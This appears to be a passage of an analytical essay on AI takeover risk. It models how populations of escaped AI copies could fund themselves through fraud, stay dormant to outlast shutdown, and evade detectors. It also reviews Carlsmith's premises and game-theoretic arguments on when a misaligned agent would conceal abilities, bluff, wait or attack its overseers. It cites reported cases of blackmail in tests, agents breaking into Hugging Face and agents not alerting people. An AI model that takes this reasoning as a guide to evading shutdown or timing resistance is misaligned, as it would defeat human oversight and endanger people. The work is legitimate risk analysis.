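This gives an exact meaning to surviving "concerted human resistance", the phrase Anthropic used in 2023 for systems that might belong above ASL-4. Let *D* be the highest shutdown rate that an organised effort could keep up for years. A population of copies survives concerted resistance if *s* stays at or above *D*. A population that grows while only a few security teams are looking for it (*d* = 0.15) might shrink quickly once governments and cloud providers work together. With *s* = 0.20 and *d* = 0.40, the 1,000 copies would fall to about 91 in a year.

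A population that fails this test could still cause years of fraud and break-ins while shrinking steadily. At *s* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.15, 1,000 copies would take ln(1,000)/0.05 = 138 months, or eleven and a half years, to dwindle to one. Raising *d* to 0.30 would cut this to just under three years.

A small population can also die out by chance even when *s* is larger than *d*. If copies start and stop at random and independently, the probability that the population eventually dies out is (d/s) raised to the power of the initial number of copies. For s = 0.20 and d = 0.15, this is 75% for an escape that begins with one copy, 5.6% for ten copies, and less than one in a million for 50. At these rates the population takes about 14 months to double on average, so a month or two of growth would change the probability only slightly.

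Nobody has measured *s* or *d* for a real population of escaped agents. Business trials and replication tests provide some evidence about *s*, but in most of them no one was trying to shut the agent down.

### What would bend the curve

Whether copies can finance new ones depends on their profit. If a copy earns *r* a month and costs *c* to run, and it costs *k* to start another, a copy that reinvests everything finances

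s = (r – c)/k

new copies a month. Suppose running a copy costs $1,000 a month and starting one costs $2,000. With earnings of $1,200 a month, *s* is 0.10, and with $1,400 it is 0.20. At d = 0.15, the difference between a population that halves in about 14 months and one that doubles in the same time is $200 a month for each copy. People who wanted to stop the copies would not have to make their businesses impossible, only somewhat less profitable.

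Identity checks make starting a copy more expensive. If a copy has to pay a helper or go through many failed applications to open an account, *k* might rise from $2,000 to $4,000, which would cut *s* from 0.20 to 0.10. The checks may also raise *d*, because they leave records that investigators can use to trace other accounts.

A limited supply of chips makes copies more expensive to run, because the agent would have to compete with AI companies for the same processors. A population of copies large enough to matter would also push up the price. If *c* rose by a fifth, to $1,200, *s* would again fall from 0.20 to 0.10. An agent could avoid paying by breaking into other people's machines, but the owners would have a strong reason to look for the agent, especially if it slowed their work.

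Demand limits growth even if costs stay the same. In the Vending-Bench games, the three models that shared a location ended with $26,554 between them, 22% less than the $34,200 they made in separate runs. Thousands of copies offering the same service would undercut one another too. This effect turns exponential growth into a curve that levels off. Suppose *s* starts at 0.20 and falls in a straight line as the population grows, reaching zero at 10,000 copies:

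s = 0.20 × (1 – N/10,000)

The number of copies stops growing when *s* equals *d*, which happens at 2,500 copies if *d* = 0.15. A population that starts at 1,000 reaches about 1,370 after a year, compared with 1,820 if demand had no limit. Copies that moved into new kinds of work would raise the maximum, so an agent with many skills would be harder to contain than one that depended on a single kind of fraud.

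False alarms would also limit how high people could raise *d*. Suppose cloud companies rent out a million servers and 1,000 of them run escaped copies. A detector that is right 99% of the time would flag 990 of those servers, along with 9,990 that belong to ordinary customers. About ten of every eleven flagged servers would belong to innocent customers, so the companies would have to investigate before switching anything off, which could give the copies time to move.

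But copies of one model share the same behaviour and flaws. If investigators learned to recognise one copy, they might find many at once, and the population would drop suddenly instead of following a smooth curve. A yearly sweep that removed 90% of the copies would cut a population of 1,820, growing at 0.05 a month, to 182. To recover fully between sweeps, the population would have to grow at ln(10)/12, or about 0.19 a month. An agent could make its copies less alike or keep some inactive, but inactive copies earn nothing and so lower *s*.

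An inactive copy is only a file, which costs little to store and produces no network traffic for investigators to notice. Shutting down every running copy could therefore fail to end the population if a person, or a program the agent had left behind, later started the file again. If the agent ran on an open-weight model, investigators could not expect to find every copy of the weights, because thousands of people would have downloaded them legally. Investigators would have to keep *s* below *d* for as long as those files remained useful.

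## How accumulated resources are argued to lead to catastrophe

A population of AI copies that supported itself financially for years might do no more harm than a large gang of fraudsters. The argument for catastrophe also requires that one or more AI systems gain so much power that people can no longer decide their own future. How likely this seems depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe, a word that writers on AI risk use for events of very different sizes.

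### Definitions of catastrophe

In 2023 Anthropic defined catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic refers instead to existential threats and fundamental destabilisation of global systems. For comparison, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, the Chernobyl accident at $770 billion, and Covid-19 at $16 trillion in the United States alone. Chernobyl would have met the 2023 definition, and Katrina came close.

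Carlsmith, following Toby Ord, uses "existential catastrophe" loosely to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Such an event need not kill anyone. For example, people could live on in comfort but permanently lose any say in what happens to the world.

An agent that shut down several countries' payment systems for a month might meet the 2023 standard even if people were still fully able to remove it. The incidents of 2026 make such a shutdown easy to imagine, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people could permanently lose control of an agent.

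### Why an opponent differs from an accident

Carlsmith distinguishes the damage that broken technology does from the damage an agent does while working to keep its power. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to contain, but a capable misaligned agent would plan ways around the people trying to contain it. It could also copy itself, and people could not remove it if new copies appeared as fast as they shut old ones down. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many backups that destroying them all would require a drastic step such as shutting down the internet or scrapping every computer.

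Armies and criminal gangs plan, but their members need pay and sleep, and nobody can quickly duplicate a skilled one. Computer worms copy themselves but do not plan. An opponent that did both would be new, so the risk would be harder to estimate from past experience, which is the usual method.

If a machine has run *n* times without failing, an engineer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because a machine with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of that record. After 10,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.03%. This assumes that the next run will resemble the earlier ones. But an agent might behave well 10,000 times because misbehaving would have failed, and then encounter a case where misbehaving would succeed. Carlsmith thinks that agents with long-term aims might behave well long after release for this reason, until something improved their chances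 of success, such as disruption caused by other misaligned systems.

A lack of precedent does not make the event likely either. It means that estimates have to rest mostly on argument.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans and that understand fairly accurately what gaining power over people would let them do. These systems also outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion.

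Carlsmith asked whether six things would happen by 2070, and gave each a probability assuming that all the earlier ones had happened. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, and he published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
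| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that would | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
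| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's figures gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. The superforecasters put the chance of all six at 1%.

After four premises, Carlsmith's figures give a 13.5% chance of trillion-dollar damage and the superforecasters' give about 10%, which is close. After the fifth, the chance that humanity loses power is 5.4% on his figures and 0.5% on theirs. Almost all of their disagreement is therefore about whether AI systems that had done enormous damage would go on to take power from humanity.

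Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. In November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* of a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. Even his original figures give about 10% if one assumes that the first two premises have come true, since dividing 0.051 by 0.65 × 0.80 gives about 0.10.

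He never claimed much precision. Using low and high values for every premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### Whether multiplying the stages biases the answer

Critics of Carlsmith's method say that an argument with many stages almost always yields a low probability. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster may estimate each stage without fully assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and may be reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%.

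A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that AI systems are equally likely to be hard or easy to keep under control, and that disaster takes four stages. Each stage has a 90% chance of happening if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. The overall chance of each stage is 50%, so a forecaster who treats the stages as independent calculates 0.5⁴, or 6%. The correct answer is (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴)/2, or 33%. Once the first stage has happened, control is probably hard, so the second stage has an 82% chance. The third and fourth have chances of 89% and 90% if all the stages before them have happened.

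The mistake in this case is failing to update, and a forecaster who updates properly can multiply the probabilities of any number of stages. In a related reply, Carlsmith says that condensing an argument into a few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong together. He rewrote his own argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was by then used to the longer version.

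The superforecasters' answers suggest the problem is real. Their median probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the probability they gave for all six together. Part of the gap may be statistical, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products.

*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises a different complaint, that Carlsmith should ask how people would reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely, rather than how they might avoid catastrophe. If reaching that state takes four achievements, each 90% likely given the ones before, the chance of managing all four is only 66%. Multiplying probabilities under this framing makes the future look worse. A consistent forecaster would get the same answer from both framings, but few people check whether their answers agree.

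Carlsmith also accepts that the product of his probabilities is a lower bound, since a system could seize power without meeting his definitions. He would add a percentage point or two to account for this.

### Whether anyone would build and release such systems

In 2021 it was reasonable to doubt that companies would want AI systems that plan, and Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that collections of narrow, specialised programs would do most of the useful work instead. There is less reason for doubt now that developers sell agents that plan and are training them for increasingly long tasks. It is less clear whether any current system understands power well enough to meet his definition.

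The objections to the premise about difficulty are stronger. Training that punishes visible power-seeking may remove much of it. Companies also have reasons not to release a system they distrust, including lawsuits, regulation and the danger to their own staff. Carlsmith thought that ordinary testing would expose many faults, and that a system would gain from pretending to be safe only if it met quite specific conditions. He therefore put the probability of the premise below 50%.

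He answers that a company can know about a fault and release the system anyway, because doing so is profitable or because a rival is about to release something similar. Managers may also misjudge how well they can control the system. Neither case requires the system to deceive anyone. But if a system could deceive its testers, ordinary testing would be much less useful.

### Tests that are either safe or informative

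Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that no test could settle whether a sufficiently capable long-term planner is safe. They first argue that if people can withhold the reward a reinforcement learning agent is trying to maximise, the agent has an incentive to remove their control over it whenever it has the chance. They extend this to any agent that plans over long periods, since people who can interfere with a plan are an obstacle to it.

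To find out whether an agent would take such a chance, testers have to offer it one. Offering a real chance is dangerous, but if the chance is staged and the agent can tell, its good behaviour is little evidence of how it would act when the chance is real.

The dilemma can be put as a simple bet. Let *q* be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that an opportunity to escape control is real. Let *G* be what it would gain by succeeding and *L* what it would lose by being caught in a staged test. It acts if

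qG > (1 – q)L, or q > L/(G + L)

With *G* = 9 and *L* = 1, the agent acts when it thinks the opportunity is more than 10% likely to be real. Testers therefore only need to keep the agent unsure whether the opportunity is real. This gets harder as agents become better at spotting artificial situations, and harder still if the agent expects people to retrain or delete it after a failed attempt, which raises *L*.

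Today's models are still often unsure whether a situation is real or a test. In the blackmail experiments by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 misbehaved far more often when it judged the situation real, and it judged many of the staged situations real. Such tests are worth running as long as models still often mistake them for real situations. Researchers may also learn to read a model's aims from its internal workings, which would avoid the dilemma.

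Cohen and colleagues propose that, without waiting for such methods, governments should prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and tightly control the resources needed to build them. If tests cannot show which systems are dangerous, a rule has to rely on something officials can observe beforehand, and computing power is an obvious candidate. The ban would require a large sacrifice, because AI companies are now competing to make agents that can carry out long projects.

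Three of the five people who signed that article also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). The paper's 25 researchers claim, more mildly, that testing can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. They want developers to carry the burden of proof through safety cases, and governments to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. They also ask AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They cite estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

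### Early failures as warnings

Weak systems will probably misbehave before strong ones do, and people can then correct the problem. This is the best reason to doubt that misaligned systems will ever cause a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith expected a good number of these "warning shots", which might include agents that lie, break out of contained environments or gain unauthorised access to resources. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did at least the last two.

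A sufficiently frightening AI failure might lead to bans that seem out of the question today. Carlsmith notes that accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and that societies have refused to clone human beings.

Carlsmith nonetheless thinks it is a mistake to rely on these warnings. Noticing a problem does not solve it, and a quick fix may hide it. For example, a developer who punishes lies can teach a model to avoid only the lies that people detect. More capable systems can better predict which behaviour people will catch, so the warnings may stop even if the fault remains. Some companies or governments will also take risks that others refuse. Carlsmith draws a comparison with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem was still growing more than 30 years later.

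Events in 2026 fit both views. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model that August, but growth in its other experiments offset most of the reduction in computing power.

### Sudden seizure and the claim of extinction

In the best-known route to catastrophe, an AI system quietly accumulates power, then acts before anyone can respond. Bengio and colleagues write that it could win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and form alliances with people or other AI systems. Since AI now writes much of the world's software, it could also plant security holes and later use them to take over the computers that run banks, supply chains and armed forces. In open conflict, it could use weapons, including biological ones. They warn that this could lead to the "marginalization or extinction of humanity", but do not say how likely that is.

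Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI argue that if anyone builds a superhuman AI system with anything like present methods, human extinction is the expected outcome. They say such a system would have uses for the energy and materials that keep people alive, and might have reason to stop people from building a rival.

Soares had set out part of the reasoning earlier, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the three premises of Carlsmith's shortened argument. These multiply to 77%, which he thought was still a little low. His figures left some hope, mostly because powerful AI might take longer to arrive than he expected.

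Much of his confidence comes from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power for one system to overcome everyone else together. He thinks gaining this advantage depends mainly on how well a system thinks. A mind that understood proteins well enough could design microscopic machines, pay people over the internet to make the first parts, and spread the machines until they could kill everybody at once. He expects the ability to come abruptly, because a design that is 90% finished does not give 90% of the power.

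Carlsmith replied that the first versions of a technology are usually poor. The first powered aeroplanes flew hundreds of feet, and crossing the Atlantic took years of improvement. He also found it harder to tell stories of a sudden takeover without microscopic machines, engineered diseases and almost unlimited hacking ability, though he conceded that the greatest danger may be something nobody has thought of. Soares considers the list easily sufficient.

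Soares's scenario also requires a designer to get very complicated physical devices right with little trial and error. Nothing observed so far shows that intelligence can replace experiments to that extent, but nobody has observed the kind of mind he describes.

### Slow accumulation inside legal markets

A patient agent might never attack anyone. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system could gain most of its power by selling goods and services that people want. It would obey the law until it was too important to remove, and the people who depended on it would defend it.

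This route is slow for an agent starting from nothing. Even $1 million growing by 30% a year would take 53 years to reach $1 trillion, or 20 years if it doubled annually. A trillion dollars is still less than 1% of what the world produces in a year. Competitors, tax authorities and anyone who questioned the company's ownership would have decades to investigate.

An agent that already runs part of a large business can skip most of those years. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI systems will not have to scheme for influence if people give it to them. Companies, governments and armies may find that they cannot keep checking AI decisions and still compete with rivals that have stopped. A misaligned agent in that position would have to do little more than wait, and the more it ran, the more disruptive it would be to switch off.

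### Gradual disempowerment

People might lose control even if no AI system were trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems can't function without them. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content.

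AI that did most work better and more cheaply than people would weaken people's influence over companies and governments. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If wages disappeared, much of that spending would too, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Strikes would achieve nothing, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

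Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but matter less and less. If the economy grew tenfold while people's purchasing power doubled, their share would fall to a fifth of its previous level, although every household would feel better off. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to live because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If incomes doubled but these resources cost five times as much, people could buy only 40% as much as before.

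Kulveit and colleagues argue that a slow loss of human power would be hard to stop, even though people would have years to notice it and could tax AI companies or pay everyone an income. They say the companies gaining from the change would use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so each loss of power would make the next harder to prevent. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, and that making each AI system do what its owner intends would not be enough.

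*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise treats gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent and no defining event. There is no one system to test or shut down, so much of the protection would have to come from how societies adopt AI and meet people's needs. The argument depends on AI improving until it can replace people almost everywhere, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this uninterrupted progress as an assumption that gradual accounts share.

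Gradual disempowerment requires much weaker assumptions about motives than a sudden seizure of power does, because it could happen without anyone having built an agent with a secret long-term aim, and most of the steps would be legal and popular. But voters, courts and owners would have to keep failing to protect their own interests for decades, which is a stronger assumption about society than a sudden seizure requires. The routes could also combine, since an agent that could not have seized power in 2026 might do so easily in a world that had already put AI in charge of its factories and armies.

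If people could depend on AI systems and still prosper, losing power to them might not be a catastrophe. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that it would be one, and Carlsmith gave 95%. The loss might be less bad if very intelligent systems converged on good values, or if the systems' own lives were worth a great deal. Carlsmith thinks there is little basis for hoping that their values would converge in this way, because a system could understand what people call right without wanting it. He objects to people losing power by accident, before anyone has decided that sharing it would be good, but he does not insist that they always keep power over AI systems, some of which may eventually deserve rights. He saw little reason to defer to forecasters on whether losing power would be a catastrophe, because that is largely a question of values.

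### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most developed case against the inference that an AI able to cause damage could also defeat humanity. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes a system's capability (what it can do) from its power (its ability to change the world around it). Power depends on what people and institutions let a system control, so a model with high test scores but no access to a bank account has very little power.

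They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly and are cautious where mistakes have serious consequences. That leaves time to apply familiar controls such as audits, monitoring, and giving each program only the access its task requires. They also doubt that an agent could gain a powerful position if it pursued goals so literally that it caused disasters. If a company asked such an agent to obtain supplies cheaply, the agent would steal them, and the company would not then let it run the factory.

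The point about literalness works less well against an agent that understands what people want and behaves accordingly until it no longer has to than against one that cannot hide its faults. The expectation of slow adoption also looks weakest inside AI companies, where tens of thousands of agents already do research at once. An agent also doesn't need permission to use systems it can break into. However, the Hugging Face attackers broke into a real company and did not turn that access into lasting control of anything, which is some evidence of a wide gap between capability and power.

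*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the objection that a misaligned agent might gain more from specialised work than from seeking power, or might be content with a moderate amount of power. It finds some merit in this but suspects that having a great deal of power would still be worthwhile compared with having a little, and concludes that the inference from misalignment to takeover should be taken seriously. A misaligned agent would still have to compare taking power with trading or waiting.

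Any agent that tried to seize power would also face other AI systems. Carlsmith expects that by the time powerful agents appear, the world will have much better defences than it had in 2021, many of them run by AI. An agent that can beat the best individual people could still lose to large organisations with good technology, and several misaligned systems with different aims might obstruct one another.

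AI systems can provide a defence only if they are reliable. Bengio and colleagues point out that people must learn to make AI systems safe before trusting powerful ones to protect them. Carlsmith adds that safe systems may cost more or perform worse, which would put defenders at a disadvantage. Copies of one model may also share a flaw or side with each other. In the Hugging Face attack, hardly any of the agents whose records METR examined considered alerting people, and none did. Systems from different developers, with different training, would make better guards, though they might all fail in the same way if every developer used similar methods.

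### What expert estimates can bear

Many people have tried to express the risk as a single number. For the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave his own estimates for Carlsmith's premises.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
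|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | All six premises true by 2070 | about 5% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | over 10% |
| Shah | Existential catastrophe by 2070 through Carlsmith's argument | 3%, later about 4% |
| Soares | Carlsmith's three-premise version, by 2070 | 77% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | All six premises true by 2070 | 1% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2200 from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI), if AGI exists by 2070 | 6% |
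| AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | median 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | median 10% |

Such estimates can double with a change in the wording of the question and the people answering it. In the survey, the median probability of extinction from losing control of advanced AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

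The people who answer are not a random sample either. Carlsmith says the friends and colleagues he discusses AI risk with are heavily selected for being worried about it. Since his November 2025 essay, he has taken a job at one of the companies he was assessing, where he expected to accept shares. Superforecasters have good records on questions that resolve within a year or two, but that accuracy may not extend to forecasts about 2070. Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards theirs because their written arguments did not persuade him.

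Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examines the evidence for a set of claims close to Carlsmith's premises. She thought it too weak to justify great confidence either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential danger or that they pose none. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats this judgement. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* similarly argues that Carlsmith's 5% estimate, though it sounds cautious, amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070.

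The imprecision matters more for some decisions than for others. If the outcome were extinction, a 1% chance would mean over 80 million deaths in expectation, so even the superforecasters' figure would justify spending heavily on safety research and outside inspection. A ban on long-term planning agents is harder to judge, because it would delay whatever good those agents could do. A government might reasonably accept that delay at 77% but not at 1%.

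## Whether an agent with resources would fight, trade or wait

An agent can gain resources without seizing them. People and companies build up wealth for decades without trying to overthrow anyone. Courts protect what they own, a revolt would probably fail and leave them with nothing, and somebody with $100 million has limited use for ten times as much. Companies have used force where these restraints were weak. The East India Company began as a trading firm and conquered much of India once its army was strong enough.

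A misaligned agent would have fewer reasons to avoid fighting, because it generally cannot legally own property that it might lose, and its owner may switch it off at any time. Whether it would fight depends on what it could expect from peace, how likely it was to win, and how much it would give up to avoid risk.

### The bargaining model of war

Political scientists ask the same question about states. War destroys lives and property, so two rivals could in principle both do better by dividing whatever they are fighting over. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to reach such a deal.

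Let 1 stand for everything the two sides could divide. Suppose the agent would win all of it with probability *p*, fighting would cost it *c*, and its peaceful share is *s*. It fights if

p – c > s

Suppose an agent would win a fight against people with probability *p*, and fighting would reduce its expected share of all resources by *c*. The agent prefers any peace that leaves it more than *p* – *c*. People win with probability 1 – *p*, and fighting reduces their expected share by *h*, so they prefer any peace that leaves them more than 1 – *p* – *h*. Both sides therefore do better with peace whenever the agent's share is between *p* – *c* and *p* + *h*. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) give an example in which people and AI systems are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of everything. Each side can expect 40% of the original total from fighting,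 so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that.

In this model, the danger comes from a gap between an agent's power and its share of resources. Suppose fighting would make the agent lose the equivalent of a tenth of all resources. An agent with a 5% chance of winning would not fight even if it owned nothing. An agent with a 50% chance would fight unless it had at least 40% of the resources, and few people would offer an AI agent that much.

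### What attitudes to risk change

The condition above assumes a risk-neutral agent, one that values resources in proportion to their amount. Suppose such an agent is certain to have 1% of all resources if it doesn't fight. If fighting uses up no resources, and the agent would get everything by winning and nothing by losing, it will fight whenever its chance of winning is above 1%.

A risk-averse agent gains less from each extra unit of resources than from the one before. If value rises with the square root of resources, a 1% share is worth √0.01 = 0.1 and everything is worth 1, so the agent would gamble a 1% share to try to win everything only if its chance of winning were above 10%. The table gives the lowest chance at which each kind of agent would gamble.

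| Sure share | Value in proportion | Value as square root | Value as fourth root |
|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 71% |

Risk aversion makes the biggest difference when an agent already has a sizeable share of the world's resources. With only a millionth of them, still a large fortune, even the square-root agent would gamble if its chance of winning were slightly better than one in a thousand. Giving an agent more to lose and making it more risk-averse therefore work best together.

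A goal that the agent can fully satisfy has an even stronger effect. Suppose an agent wants $1 million and has no use for more. If it has $900,000, it would risk that sum only for a better than 90% chance of reaching $1 million, and once it has the million it has no reason to gamble. An agent that wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible never reaches that point, because the last computer it acquires is as useful as the first.

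### Broken promises, hidden strength and waiting

Fearon argued that rivals may fight because they cannot trust each other's promises or learn each other's strength. Both problems could be worse between people and AI systems.

Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of winning a fight with people, but they believe its chance is 10%, and the agent would lose a tenth of everything at stake by fighting, whatever the outcome. People would see no need to offer it anything, but it would rather fight than accept a share below 30%. The agent could prove its strength by revealing the security hole it planned to use, but people would then close the hole. An agent therefore has a reason to conceal its abilities if it is strong and to bluff if it is weak. Salib and Goldstein oppose a right to privacy for AI systems because such a right would make their abilities harder to estimate.

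Promises would be hard to rely on because no court could enforce an agreement not to destroy the other side if the injured party no longer existed to bring a case. AI agents have already broken promises to each other in simulations with much less at stake, such as the vending-machine game in which Claude Opus 5 kept breaking truces.

Shifting power makes the problem of promises worse. Suppose the agent's chance of winning is 10% today and will be 40% next year, and each side would lose a tenth of everything by fighting. People who fight today can expect 90% – 10% = 80%. If they wait, the agent could expect 40% – 10% = 30% from fighting, so they would have to give it at least that much and would keep at most 70%, which is less than they can expect from fighting now. Both sides would prefer that the agent promise to accept a small share, but it could break that promise once it was stronger.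 Ignoring what either side gets in the meantime, fighting early is better for people when the shift in the odds is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, here 30 points against 20.

Acting early against an AI system can do far less damage than a war between states. A company can shut down a model in its own data centre within minutes and lose only the value of the model's work. But its managers first have to at least suspect that the model is dangerous, and they usually have commercial reasons to keep it running.

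The same shift in power gives the agent a reason to wait. If it would get nothing after being caught or replaced, waiting a year is worthwhile if it has more than a 25% chance of surviving that year, since 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. An agent hidden on rented servers might have a good chance of lasting that long, but a model inside a company might expect its developer to replace it within months. It would then have to gamble at poor odds, hope that its successor shared its aims, or look for a deal.

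A waiting agent may behave just like one that is content to trade, so years of peaceful trade would be weak evidence of its intentions.

### Property and contract rights for AI systems

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, think current law pushes humans and AI systems towards conflict. A developer owns its AI systems and may delete or retrain them at will. If a system resists, police and governments will take the developer's side. The developer gets most of the benefit of shutting down a misaligned system, while everyone bears the risk of retaliation.

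They model this situation as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. An attack by people includes shutting the system down or changing its goals. The payoffs are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

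The AI scores more by attacking, whatever people do. It gets 1,000 rather than 0 if they attack, and 5,000 rather than 3,000 if they don't. The same is true for people, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Threats of punishment do not help, because the AI already expects people to shut it down.

The result depends on the assumption that either side gains a large advantage by striking first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other plausible payoffs produce different games, including some in which peace is stable from the start. They chose this game partly because it is the hardest to escape.

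A right not to be deleted is a remedy only for some payoffs. If attacking someone who does not fight back were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to transfer at least 1,000 to the AI to make obedience as good as revolt. That would leave them with at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. People also give something up each time they honour the right, so the AI would have reason to doubt that they would keep doing so.

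Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goal. Either side could sue the other over a deal of that size. In their model, each side gains 3 from each exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it would gain from a successful attack.

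Their own figures show how fragile this peace could be. Trading still gains an AI nothing if people attack first, so it has to be confident that they will trade too. Let *q* be its estimate of the chance that they will, and *V* the value of the whole trading relationship. Trading is the better choice if

qV > 5,000q + 1,000(1 – q), or q > 1,000/(V – 4,000)

At V = 5,001, the AI would have to be 99.9% sure of people's intentions, but at V = 10,000 it would need to be only about 17% sure. Trade has to be worth far more than an attack before two suspicious sides can rely on it. Salib and Goldstein accept that mutual attack remains stable even with contract rights. They want governments to grant the rights before AI systems are dangerous, partly because giving up profitable control over weak systems would be a believable sign of good intentions.

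They also leave out discounting, saying that it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But for an impatient agent, no number would be enough. If each exchange is worth a fraction *g* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 – g), which exceeds 5,000 only if *g* is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, an agent that valued next year's payoffs at less than about 80% of today's would never earn enough from trade to match a successful attack. An agent that expected its developer to replace it within a year would be in that position. The proposal therefore suits patient agents with secure futures much better than today's models, which companies regularly retire.

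For trade to last, people must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone less able than yourself can be worthwhile. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour would lose $500 in billings by doing them, so she is better off paying a slower accountant $300. Likewise, an AI with the goal of finding prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers if robots doing the same work would use up scarce chips.

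Whether an AI would trade or fight depends on which resource is scarce. People do not need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. If energy limited the AI, keeping people alive would use energy it needed, and Salib and Goldstein agree that it would then have a strong incentive to take the power supply for itself. Comparative advantage guarantees that some exchange is worthwhile, but the wage may not cover food and housing. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could become immensely rich from this trade, but they do not claim that this will happen.

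The evidence cited for a link between trade and peace comes from studies of people. One review found about twice as many studies associating trade with peace as the opposite. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The people studied had broadly similar abilities and could not copy themselves, so the studies provide little evidence about trade with a partner whose power might double in months.

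### Deals with misaligned systems

A company could offer an agent a deal without waiting for the law to change. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes payment as a third line of defence, for cases where a developer has failed both to give a model the right aims and to keep it under control. The developer would offer the model money or computing power to work honestly or to reveal that it was misaligned.

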